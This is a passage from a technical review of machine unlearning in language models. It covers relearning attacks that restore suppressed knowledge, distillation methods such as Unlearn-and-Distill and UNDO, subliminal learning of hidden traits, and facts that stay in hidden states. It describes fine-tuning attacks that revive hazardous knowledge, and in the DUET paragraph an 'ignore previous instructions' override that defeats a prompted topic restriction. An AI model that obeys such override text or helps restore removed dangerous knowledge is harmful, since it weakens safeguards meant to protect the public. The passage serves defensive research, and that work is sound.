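| Target clause only | All runs, 7 epochs | All runs, 10 epochs | All runs, 17 epochs |
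| All clauses | All runs, 9 epochs | All runs, 10 epochs | No runs |
| Other clauses only | 46% of runs, 37 epochs | 83% of runs, 14 epochs | No runs |

The last row resembles Deeb and Roger's held-out recovery test, because the fine-tuning data did not contain the target clause. When clauses shared inputs, fine-tuning on the other clauses restored the target clause in 83% of runs after gradient ascent, 100% after the task-vector method, and 6% after distillation.

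The distilled network is a reasonable substitute for an oracle, which Kodama and colleagues did not train, because its training data left out the clause. The gradient-ascent network relearned the clause in less than half the time the distilled one took, so gradient ascent had only suppressed it. It is less clear why the distilled network failed to relearn the clause when trained on all the clauses together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding has little room for another clause, but each epoch also contained fewer examples of the target clause, and 60 epochs may have been too few.

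They also tested whether recovery retraces the erasure by measuring, for each neuron and clause, what fraction of the recovery movement lay along the line of the erasure movement. The averages were at least 0.91 after the task-vector method and between 0.71 and 1.00 after gradient ascent, whereas random movement would give roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of these sizes. They conclude that fine-tuning reverses the erasure. The return of the clause is stronger evidence for this than the fractions are. The inputs of a clause all play the same role, so almost any training would move their weights together, and the measure also counts movement in either direction along the line.

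### Why fine-tuning on retained data is not enough

One gentle way to unlearn something is to fine-tune the model only on the data it should retain, in the hope that it forgets the rest. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves that this fails in linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The proof assumes that the model has more weights than training examples, that the data follow a linear rule without noise, and that the original model fits every example perfectly. It also assumes that fine-tuning ends at the set of weights closest to the original ones that fits the retained data.

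A model with two weights shows why. The retained example has input $(1,0)$ and answer 2, and the forgotten example has input $(0,1)$ and answer 3. Training from zero on both gives the weights $(2,3)$. The error on the retained example is then zero, so its gradient is also zero, and further training on it leaves the weights unchanged. An oracle trained from zero on the retained example alone would have the weights $(2,0)$.

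In general, if $w_o$ is the original model and $w_r$ is a set of weights that gives the right answers on the retained data, fine-tuning produces

$$w_t = (I-P_t)\,w_o + P_t\,w_r.$$

Here $P_t$ keeps only the part of the weights that lies in directions spanned by the fine-tuning inputs. Fine-tuning can change only that part. The model still perfectly fits the examples it was meant to forget, even if they share features with the retained ones, because the original model already fit both.

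Ding and colleagues propose setting the weights that only the forgotten data use to zero before fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, this gives $(2,0)$, which matches the oracle exactly. When the forgotten and retained data share features, zeroing the weights for those features damages predictions on the retained data, so they recommend keeping them. They also tried to make an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. After ordinary fine-tuning on the other nine, the classifier still labeled 91.6% of the forgotten class correctly, while their masking method reduced this to below 0.1%. However, the practical version of the method also trains on wrong labels for the forgotten images, so the low accuracy could be suppression, and they did not test relearning.

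The theorem applies to unlearning without a forget term, so it isn't evidence against gradient ascent or NPO. But the same geometry helps explain why fine-tuning on other data can restore knowledge after a forget step. Suppose a retained input and a forgotten input both have length one and cosine similarity $c$. Moving the weights along the forgotten input to lower its prediction by $a$ also lowers the retained prediction by $ac$. Fine-tuning repairs the retained prediction by moving the weights a distance $ac$ along the retained input, which raises the forgotten prediction by $ac^2$. This undoes a fraction $c^2$ of the forgetting, or 81% if $c=0.9$ but only 1% if $c=0.1$.

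In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) observed this kind of repair in knowledge-graph embeddings, models that represent each entity as a vector and score a fact from the vectors of its two entities and their relation. After unlearning with one existing method, a model ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as an oracle did. Both were then trained on the same set of other true facts. The oracle gained some ground by inferring the missing facts from related ones, but the unlearned model gained more, and the excess was about as large as its original loss. They traced this recovery to entities that appear in both the forgotten facts and the new training data, and wrote a loss that predicts the recovery and favours edits that will survive it. Across two graphs and three kinds of model, the new loss cut the excess recovery by 46% to 82% compared with the strongest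 earlier method, but did not eliminate it.

### A single gradient-ascent step

Against these failures stands a positive theorem about gradient ascent itself. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks that sort inputs into two classes. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Training changes only the first layer of weights. If it continues for long enough, it pushes the weights towards a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin for the size of the weights. Near such a solution, and up to an overall scale, the weights are approximately a sum with one term for each training example:

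$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta N(x_i,\theta)$$

Here $N(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct class (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the example contributes. A gradient-ascent step on one example moves the weights in exactly the direction that shrinks that example's term, and a step of the right size cancels the term without changing the others.

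The unlearned network must also be a good solution for the retained data, so Melamed and colleagues assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Cancelling one example's term then hardly changes the outputs for other examples. A small step can still switch a neuron on or off for some input, but they show that a tiny correction would restore the original pattern of active neurons, so the unlearned network is very close to an approximate solution for the retained data. The result extends to unlearning several examples at once if each gets its own step size.

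The theorem's near-perpendicular assumption is very strict. With $m$ examples and $n$ neurons, inner products between inputs can be at most $0.01/(4mn)$, which is 0.0000025 for ten examples and a hundred neurons. Random vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$, so they would need more than 100 billion dimensions to meet this limit. The true requirement may be looser. In a small experiment that Melamed and colleagues ran with ten examples in 1,000 dimensions, the approximation still got worse as the step size moved away from the theorem's value.

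The theorem also doesn't quite establish removal. For linear models, the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as those of a model retrained without the example, so both models should learn the example at about the same speed. But a ReLU network may have many suitable solutions, and the theorem only shows that the unlearned network is near one of them. Retraining might reach a different one. Melamed and colleagues did not test relearning.

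The theorem also concerns the influence of particular examples, not knowledge that many examples support. In one case, the data form two clusters, and the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly because it learned the same rule from the remaining points in each cluster. A developer trying to remove a fact that thousands of documents mention would have to cancel the contribution of every one, including documents nobody had identified.

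### Choosing among models that fit the retained data

An overparameterized model has enough adjustable weights to fit its training data in many ways. In the two-weight example, $(2,3)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,-50)$ all give the right answer for the retained input. Because many models, including the original, have low loss on the retained data, a developer cannot use that loss to tell which of them have lost the fact targeted for unlearning.

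Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, propose choosing the simplest model that fits the retained data, where "simplest" might mean having the smallest weights or the fewest active neurons. Their method looks for a change $\Delta$ to the original weights $\theta^*$ that solves

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta^*+\Delta)+\hat R(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta^*,x_i)^\top\Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

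$R$ measures complexity, $\hat R$ penalizes changes that are too large or in the wrong layers, and $f$ is the model's prediction. The constraint requires the change to leave predictions on the retained data the same, to a first approximation. In the two-weight example, only the second weight can change, and making the weights as small as possible sets it to zero, which gives the oracle, $(2,0)$.

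Block and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, the method finds exactly the simplest model that fits the data. If training from scratch also ends at that model, as it does in the example when the weights start at zero, the unlearned weights are identical to the oracle's, and no relearning test could tell them apart. This is a counterexample to the universal claim because the method starts from trained weights and uses gradients to find how to change them.

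The guarantee weakens when neurons are nonlinear. For a two-layer network, Block and colleagues prove that their method can fit the retained data with no more active neurons than retained examples. They say that clearing the inactive neurons leaves no trace of the larger dataset. But the remaining active neurons keep their original first-layer weights, which the forgotten data helped shape, so the proof does not rule out faster relearning of that data.

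They also tested a practical version on a small network that had learned a sine curve with some false points mixed in. After 100 epochs of unlearning, the largest error against the true curve was typically 1.07 with their method, 1.85 with fine-tuning on retained points, and 27.7 with gradient ascent. Even the smallest of these errors is as large as the height of the curve.

Another of their theorems states that when a model fits all its data perfectly, unlearning steps based on loss gradients do nothing except add whatever random noise the method includes. This seems to contradict Melamed and colleagues' theorem, but the two use different losses. The first uses squared error, whose gradient is exactly zero at a perfect fit. Melamed and colleagues use logistic loss, the kind language models train on. It keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so its gradient becomes tiny but never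 reaches zero, and a large enough step size can compensate for the small gradient.

### When forgotten and retained data overlap

Near-perpendicular data favour gradient ascent. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show that it can fail badly when the forgotten and retained data are correlated. They analyse a form of gradient difference and find that, even in logistic regression, a simple classifier, some forget sets cause it to move the model away from the oracle from the start. In those cases, it would be better to leave the original model alone.

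The paper illustrates the reason with four identical training examples, two of which the model must forget. A model retrained without those two would still learn from the other two. But gradient ascent on the forgotten pair cancels gradient descent on the retained pair, so the model behaves as if all four were gone. In the paper's small nonlinear example, this leads the model to a worse solution, which gets 10 of the 12 retained examples right instead of 11. Later fine-tuning on the retained data cannot correct this, because the solution is a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss.

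Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove an apparently more general result in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. If two linear models are trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, then unlearned with gradient ascent on the forget set alone, at least one must eventually be far from any single retrained target. This is because each unlearning step multiplies the models' disagreement about the forget set. With one forgotten input of length one and a step size of 0.1, the disagreement grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 38 times in 20 steps.

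They saw similar divergence in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, including when they used NPO. For example, one epoch of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first of four fine-tuning stages, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. This shows that the outputs changed at different rates, but not which model would relearn faster.

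Yu and colleagues proved that no gradient unlearning method that works without retained data can match a retrained model's predictions for every training history. This does not prove that gradient unlearning cannot remove knowledge. The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, and an unlearned model could lose the knowledge and still differ from the retrained model in other predictions.

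### From small models to language models

The linear counterexample disproves the starting-weights claim only in its universal form. The qualified version, about knowledge from pretraining and methods that use much less compute than retraining, concerns models for which the assumptions behind the positive proofs mostly fail. Large language models do not fit their pretraining text perfectly, their knowledge overlaps heavily, and nobody can list the weights used only for the forgotten data. The theory of relearning is similarly limited. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains how related but harmless text can revive unlearned knowledge, using an approximation that describes small updates well. The explanation applies to knowledge acquired in fine-tuning but not to knowledge acquired in pretraining, where the approximation is inaccurate.

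The failed assumptions suggest that knowledge should be easiest to remove when a network has memorised its training examples separately. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) analyses a small two-layer network whose training examples each mix a shared signal with their own random noise. When noise dominates, the network memorises examples separately, their gradients hardly align, and unlearning can easily move the network away from its trained solution. When the signal dominates, forgetting one example disturbs many others. Chang and Khanna also added noise to a larger image classifier's training images to encourage memorisation. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, though runs varied widely. The higher loss shows that the outputs changed, but the knowledge may only have been suppressed.

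Deeb and Roger's made-up birthdays look like the memorised case, since nothing else the model had learned could help it predict them. Facts from pretraining are closer to the shared-signal case, since they recur in many wordings alongside related facts. The proofs are therefore compatible with the apparent removal of the birthdays and the high recovery rates for pretrained facts, but they do not settle whether a better method could remove pretrained facts.

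## Copying an unlearned model into fresh or damaged weights

Output-based unlearning may fail in language models because it aims at the wrong outputs, and the proofs for small networks do not rule this out. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of forgotten text, whereas a model that never learned a topic still makes ordinary, uninformed guesses about it. Training toward those guesses might change the network more deeply. Lee and colleagues tested this idea with the best possible target, the predictions of an oracle model.

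### Matching an oracle

An oracle is practical only when pretraining takes little compute, so Lee and colleagues trained small models of their own. In the language experiment, the original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on the English, because Korean was the ability to be unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the models had 300 million parameters. The original was trained on all four operations mixed with English text, while the oracle's training data had more English in place of multiplication and division.

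They then trained two students to copy the oracle's predictions. One student was the original model, and the other started from random weights. Both minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The text $x$ included the forgotten material, so the students also learned to copy the oracle's poor predictions on Korean. For both students the loss fell to nearly zero.

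The relearning test fine-tuned each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps. That came to about 8 million tokens in the language experiment, less than 1% of the Korean that the original had seen in pretraining. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result that any of them gave at each point. The pattern was the same for Korean and for arithmetic:

| Model | Starting weights | Learned from | Relearning |
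|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Text without the forgotten domain | Slow |
| Fresh student | Random | The oracle's predictions | Slow |
| Original model as student | Trained on both domains | The oracle's predictions | Fast |

The fresh student had the same teacher, text and loss as the original model, so it controls for other explanations of why the original relearned so fast. If the oracle's predictions on Korean text had taught the original something useful about Korean, or if the KL loss were a poor way to copy a model, the fresh student should have relearned quickly too. The remaining difference between the two models is their starting weights.

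In the toy network from earlier, with output $z=g(k_1+k_2)$, two models can have identical outputs and still differ in this way. Suppose the oracle has an open gate ($g=1$) and empty stores, so its output for the fact is zero. The original model can match that output by closing its gate ($g=0$), while its stores still add up to 5.83. No loss computed from outputs can then distinguish the two models. But one relearning step of size 0.15 raises the matched model's output to 5.10 and the oracle's to only 0.30.

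The experiment also counts against a simple version of the small-update claim, in which unlearning fails because it is brief and gentle. In the language experiment, the original model was trained to copy the oracle for a full pass over the English and Korean text, at the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. More of the same training would probably have done little, because the gradient shrinks as the model's predictions approach the oracle's.

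A loss on outputs failed when applied to weights that already held the knowledge, but the fresh student also learned from outputs alone, so the experiment doesn't rule out using such a loss to produce a model without the knowledge. The experiment didn't test losses on internal activations, which might distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge. It also tested only broad skills that made up a large part of a small model's training, and a single fact in a large model might behave differently.

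There is also no unique oracle. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes models that learned invented facts and reference models given the same training without those facts. Rebuilding the reference from fresh random draws shifted the scores of individual facts by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The paper also reports that a model can score well for matching the reference on prompts used in training and still retain some of the knowledge.

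### Replacing the oracle with an unlearned teacher

A developer who had an oracle would simply release it. The practical question is whether a fresh student still relearns slowly when its teacher is an ordinary unlearned model, which has the knowledge but does not show it. Lee and colleagues call this procedure Unlearn-and-Distill. It has two steps:

1. Unlearn the original model with a standard method, using a small labelled forget set and retain set.
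2. Train a randomly initialised model to copy the unlearned model's predictions on the pretraining text, without removing the forgotten domain from that text.

For the first step they tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. MaxEnt suppressed the knowledge thoroughly. After 100 training steps, the loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic experiment, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction fell by eight points.

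The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle, so most of a teacher's hidden knowledge did not transfer to its student. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher itself performed poorly. It still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, and its accuracy had dropped to 62% on those it was meant to retain. Its student relearned more slowly than it did, but the difference was smaller than for the other student-teacher pairs.

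Relearning is slow only in relative terms. In the discussion under the forum post that announced the paper, Lee and colleagues note that even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy in arithmetic under the same attack. Removal in this sense only means that an attacker has to teach the skill again, which doesn't take long for multiplication up to 20 times 20.

Unlearn-and-Distill reduces labelling more than computation. The student takes as many training steps as the original model did in pretraining. But only the forget and retain sets need labels, and they made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language experiment, whereas data filtering requires a decision about every document.

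Fabien Roger, co-author of the held-out recovery test, questioned this saving in the forum discussion, since a developer could train a classifier on the same small labelled set and use it to filter the rest of the data. Roger suspects that an RMU model already behaves roughly like such a classifier, producing noise if the text looks harmful and normal predictions otherwise. If so, distilling from it is effectively a form of data filtering.

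Lee and colleagues replied that a developer can test and adjust an unlearned teacher before training the student, but can see the effect of filtering only after pretraining. Roger was not convinced, because a teacher that refuses to help with a weapon may still make informative predictions on related pretraining text. Testing the teacher's behaviour would then miss knowledge that the student could learn from those predictions. This is a good objection to the claim about convenience, but it doesn't affect the main result, since a student that relearns slowly has lost the knowledge whether or not filtering would have been simpler.

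### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Starting from random weights discards everything the original model learned, including what the developer wants to keep. Lee and colleagues therefore tried discarding only part of it, with a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It begins with an unlearned model, as before. The student is a damaged copy of that model, with weights

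$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random values like those normally used to initialise a network. The student then learns to copy the undamaged unlearned model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

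The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to remove. The noise scale $\beta$ sets the size of the random values that replace them. At $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from fully random weights. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the setting used in most comparisons with other methods, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives noise about 6% as large as in a standard random initialization.

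Most of the damage at that setting comes from shrinking, and in the experiments $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$. Yet shrinking itself destroys no information. If $\beta=0$, anyone who knows $\alpha$ can divide every weight by $1-\alpha$ and recover the unlearned model, including its hidden knowledge. The removal must therefore happen during distillation. Shrinking probably makes all the network's predictions worse, so distillation has large errors to correct. Those corrections would then rebuild the abilities visible in the teacher's outputs and overwrite some of the hidden knowledge. In oracle matching, the original model needed no rebuilding.

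Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to the oracle:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten material after a relearning attack. A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the model relearned no better than the oracle. As $\alpha$ increased from 0.1 to 0.8, robustness and compute rose together. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 before robustness improved meaningfully.

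At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as the oracle and took 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining on filtered data. Weaker settings required less computation. At $\alpha=0.6$, the student needed text amounting to about 35% of the pretraining data for the language task and 20% for arithmetic. It also resisted relearning better at that setting than every other method in the comparison, including two designed for robustness and one, UNDIAL, that uses distillation without damaging the weights.

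Roger called these results underwhelming. From the curves, he estimated that getting half the oracle's robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, whereas one might have hoped to get nearly all of it with 1%. Lee and colleagues agreed that this was a substantial amount of compute but said that no such trade-off had existed before.

They also suspect that their figures for the computation UNDO needs are too high. Distillation normally takes far less computation than pretraining (one commenter expected about 10%), yet in these experiments the two took about the same. This may be because they did not tune the temperature, a setting that controls how concentrated the teacher's probabilities are on the most likely tokens, or because their original models had too little pretraining. If the second reason is right, the percentages are a poor guide to how much computation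 UNDO would need for a commercial model.

### The test on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and measured its knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with WMDP. They had neither Google's pretraining data nor the resources to repeat much of the training. The distillation used 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma.

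This limited how much damage they could repair. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and distillation, it scored 49% at $\alpha=0.25$, 37% at $\alpha=0.35$ and 25% at $\alpha=0.6$, which is no better than guessing. So they used $\alpha=0.25$, with $\beta=0$. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data at $\alpha=0.6$ as the small language model did, distillation would take about 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as they had.

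Even so, UNDO slowed relearning for every combination of subject and unlearning method, against attacks that varied the data, format and learning rate. It also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points. Other robust methods offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small models.

The Gemma result shows that light damage adds some resistance in a model that other people trained on realistic data. It does not show that the knowledge was removed, because there was no oracle version of Gemma to compare with and the setting that worked best in small models was not feasible. Lee and colleagues expect developers with more data and computing power to do better. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published the full comparison, with an oracle and a fresh student, on a model this large.

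### Distillation without damage

Several papers from 2026 use distillation but leave the trained weights undamaged. The oracle-matching result suggests that their methods should mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it, at least when the knowledge comes from pretraining, and the tests they report are too mild to show otherwise.

*DUET* (2026) describes training a model to copy how it behaves when a prompt tells it to avoid a topic. An instruction to ignore previous instructions easily defeats the prompt alone, raising the model's score on Harry Potter questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the 40.0 it scored with no prompt. After distillation, the same instruction raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is useful protection for a closed-weight model, but the attack changed no weights, so the result doesn't show whether the model would relearn the topic with further training.

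*SHRED* (2026) trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of selected tokens. To test relearning, the researchers unlearned a tenth of TOFU, fine-tuned the model on 40 of the forgotten examples for 200 steps, and compared it with a retrained model given the same 40 examples. They describe the unlearned model as resilient. The comparison with a retrained model is a strength, but the result may not carry over from TOFU to facts learned in pretraining.

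*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) also shrinks the weights, but it does so to find a target for distillation, trying to estimate the oracle's predictions without training an oracle. The two-weight regression from earlier shows the principle. The original weights were $(2,3)$, the oracle's were $(2,0)$, and only the first weight mattered for the retained data. Shrinking both weights by 10% gives $(1.8,\,2.7)$. Retraining on the retained example restores the first weight, giving $(2,\,2.7)$. The second weight has dropped by 0.3, and multiplying that change by ten gives $(2,0)$, the oracle's weights.

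The trained model then learns to copy this estimated oracle on forget-set text and to keep its original predictions on retained text. The paper proves that the procedure converges to the oracle if the model is linear in its weights, or close enough to be treated as linear.

This is consistent with oracle matching. In the two-weight regression, each weight appears directly in a prediction, so a model that copies the oracle's predictions must also copy its weights. A deep network can make the same predictions as the oracle while still storing the knowledge and suppressing its use. Oracle matching may well find a better target than gradient ascent does, but when Lee and colleagues trained their original model to match the true oracle, it still relearned the knowledge quickly.

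*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) runs a similar test on models of a more realistic size. The teacher is one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data, and the student is Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. The student copies the teacher on prompts from WMDP's biology texts. This resembles the part of the oracle-matching experiment in which the original model was the student, except that here the teacher and student are unrelated.

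The robustness test fine-tunes this student and an RMU version of Zephyr on grade-school maths problems for four epochs. It can show whether harmless fine-tuning accidentally restores the biology knowledge. An attacker who wanted that knowledge back would fine-tune on biology, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean, and a good result on maths problems would be weak evidence of robustness to that attack.

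### What passes through the teacher's outputs

In *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal post about the paper, Lee explains why hidden knowledge might stay behind in the teacher. A fresh student builds its internal structure from the teacher's outputs alone. If those outputs never express the unwanted ability, nothing in the training rewards the student for acquiring it. Lee calls this informal account speculative, but it suggests two ways distillation could fail.

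One explanation is that the teacher's outputs do express the ability, in places where nobody looked. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of which is secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret one from the training text. Given the words "the company's data centre is in", the teacher still assigns a high probability to both cities. The student learns both from a sentence that mentions only the public one, because it learns from the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next word.

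They saw leaks of this kind in small models trained on children's stories. In one experiment, they removed the material to be forgotten from the distillation text without first unlearning it from the teacher, and the student still did well on that material. Removing the text alone did work for Korean, probably because a model rarely has to make predictions about Korean when it reads English. In another experiment, they unlearned a teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. Trees can come up almost anywhere in a children's story, so the unlearning presumably missed many relevant contexts.

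*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found such leaks even in random data, which have no pattern to learn. Student models were trained on a teacher's full output probabilities for some of the examples the teacher had memorised. They then gave correct answers for other examples that the teacher had memorised but they had never seen, sometimes with perfect accuracy. A student given enough of these probabilities may be able to match them only by reproducing the teacher's whole function.

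The teachers in that result had not unlearned anything, so it is weaker evidence against Unlearn-and-Distill than it sounds. A student that reproduces all of an unlearned teacher's behavior also reproduces the suppression. How much knowledge leaks to the student depends on how completely the teacher's outputs hide it across all the text the student sees, which explains why the weak RMU teacher in arithmetic produced a weaker student. Complete suppression may be hard to achieve in biology, and harder to check, because dangerous and harmless facts share much of their context.

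The other possible failure is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to that trait. In the best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect, attributed it to shared starting weights, because a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student that started from the same weights towards the teacher. Lee's post gives this as another reason why a student with fresh weights is safe.

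These traits can include abilities. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. A second copy of the same base model, the student, then learned from the teacher's word probabilities on unrelated text, with all digits and task-related words filtered out. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student learned from the words the teacher produced instead of the probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variance.

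This is a reason for caution about UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of the teacher and learns from the teacher's probabilities. The student could reduce its loss by moving its shrunken weights back towards the teacher's, which still contain the hidden knowledge. That may partly explain why light damage gives only partial resistance. However, the comparison is imperfect because Dubiński and colleagues' teacher could perform the task when asked, whereas an unlearned teacher does not show its hidden ability.

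Fresh weights do not block subliminal learning entirely. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small models on preferences for animals. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of any control student, and measured how much it had risen:

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Share of students above every control | Median rise among them |
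|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared starting weights, but it is usually much weaker without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. A preference for owls is also far simpler to pass on than knowledge of virology. For a student with fresh weights, leaks through badly suppressed outputs look like a larger risk than this kind of transfer.

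### Whether this is still unlearning

One objection to calling these results a success for unlearning is that the method that works best trains a new model from random weights for as long as the old one took. People who think unlearning can only suppress knowledge never denied that retraining works, so relying on it seems to concede their point.

Lee largely accepts this. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes the paper as more an argument that robust unlearning after training may be impossible, or at least impractical, than a new method. Lee reasons that many behaviours share the same weights, so how hard it is to remove one depends on how much of the shared structure has to change. He suspects that no efficient method will ever work on ordinary dense networks. He also warns that damage is necessary but may leave the knowledge in place, so a damaged model needs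 its own relearning test.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Oracle matching shows that one kind of objective, a loss on outputs, leaves knowledge in trained weights even with an ideal target. It gives no reason to think that every other objective must do the same. Lee also says in a footnote that there is no formal argument for the underlying assumption.

Unlearn-and-Distill is a form of retraining in which the teacher's predictions, rather than a data filter, keep the knowledge out. The final model never had the knowledge, so the method is not post-hoc gradient-based unlearning as defined here. UNDO is harder to classify because its student starts from trained weights, though greatly shrunken ones, and changes them by gradient steps. At UNDO's strongest setting, the student relearned the removed knowledge as slowly as the oracle, and that knowledge came from pretraining. This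 result would refute the starting-weights claim, but the claim covers only methods that need much less computation than retraining, and UNDO needs 60 to 80% as much.

How to classify UNDO therefore depends on how much computation it needs relative to pretraining, which these experiments measured poorly. If distilling a large, fully trained model takes a tenth of its pretraining computation, as the forum commenter expected, a strong UNDO run might take less than that. It would then be hard to deny that a method starting from trained weights had removed pretrained knowledge with modest computation. If UNDO needs nearly as much computation as retraining, the pessimists are right in practice.

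For some developers, it hardly matters whether unlearning removes knowledge from a large model or only suppresses it. Many already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. It would be hard to retrain the released student to recover the knowledge, and the teacher, which still contains it, would stay on the developer's servers. The method would add more cost for a developer who wants to release the large model itself, or who has already tuned a finished product and would have to repeat that work on the student.

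The method might also need less computation if the damage were more targeted. UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so most of the repair goes into restoring abilities that nobody wanted to remove. Roger guesses that more selective noise could give nearly full robustness with 1% of the computation used in pretraining. Lee and colleagues think this is promising for single facts, which other research has often traced to specific parts of a network, but less so for broad abilities such as deception, which draw on many parts. Neither Roger nor Lee and colleagues had tested the idea.

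## Objectives that act on internal activations

Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO replace or damage the trained weights, which takes a large share of pretraining's computation. Another response to the failure of output losses takes less computation. It keeps the trained weights and applies the loss to the model's activations instead of its final predictions. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long list of numbers a language model computes at every layer between reading a token and predicting the next one.

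If the output claim fully explains why unlearned models relearn so fast, a loss on activations should slow relearning to near an oracle's pace. Relearning should stay fast if training can block knowledge inside the network as easily as at the output.

### What each kind of loss can miss

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves that a model's last hidden state can contain a fact even when its output carries no information about that fact. For example, suppose the last hidden state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the model gives the answer "1948" a score of $a+b$ and "1949" a score of $-a+b$. The probabilities of the two answers depend only on the difference between their scores, so $b$ has no effect on them. If the model sets $a$ to zero and records the correct year in $b$, it gives each year a probability of one half, but anyone who reads $b$ learns the year.

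The theorem generalises this. Let $S$ be the forgotten answer, $R$ the last hidden state, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. Along some direction in $R$, the answer produces a signal with variance $\sigma^2$, on top of noise with variance $\tau^2$. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much a unit of movement in that direction changes the scores, apart from any amount it adds to all of them equally. If signal and noise are normally distributed and the noise is independent of the answer and the text, then

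$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

If the signal variance is 15 times the noise variance, the hidden state contains at least two bits of information about the answer, enough to identify one of four options. This is true even when $\varepsilon=0$ and the output contains no information about the answer.

The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Experiments in the same paper suggest that unlearning produces something similar. When asked for a year from a news story, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a new decoder trained on the model's 28th layer gave the correct answer, 2005.

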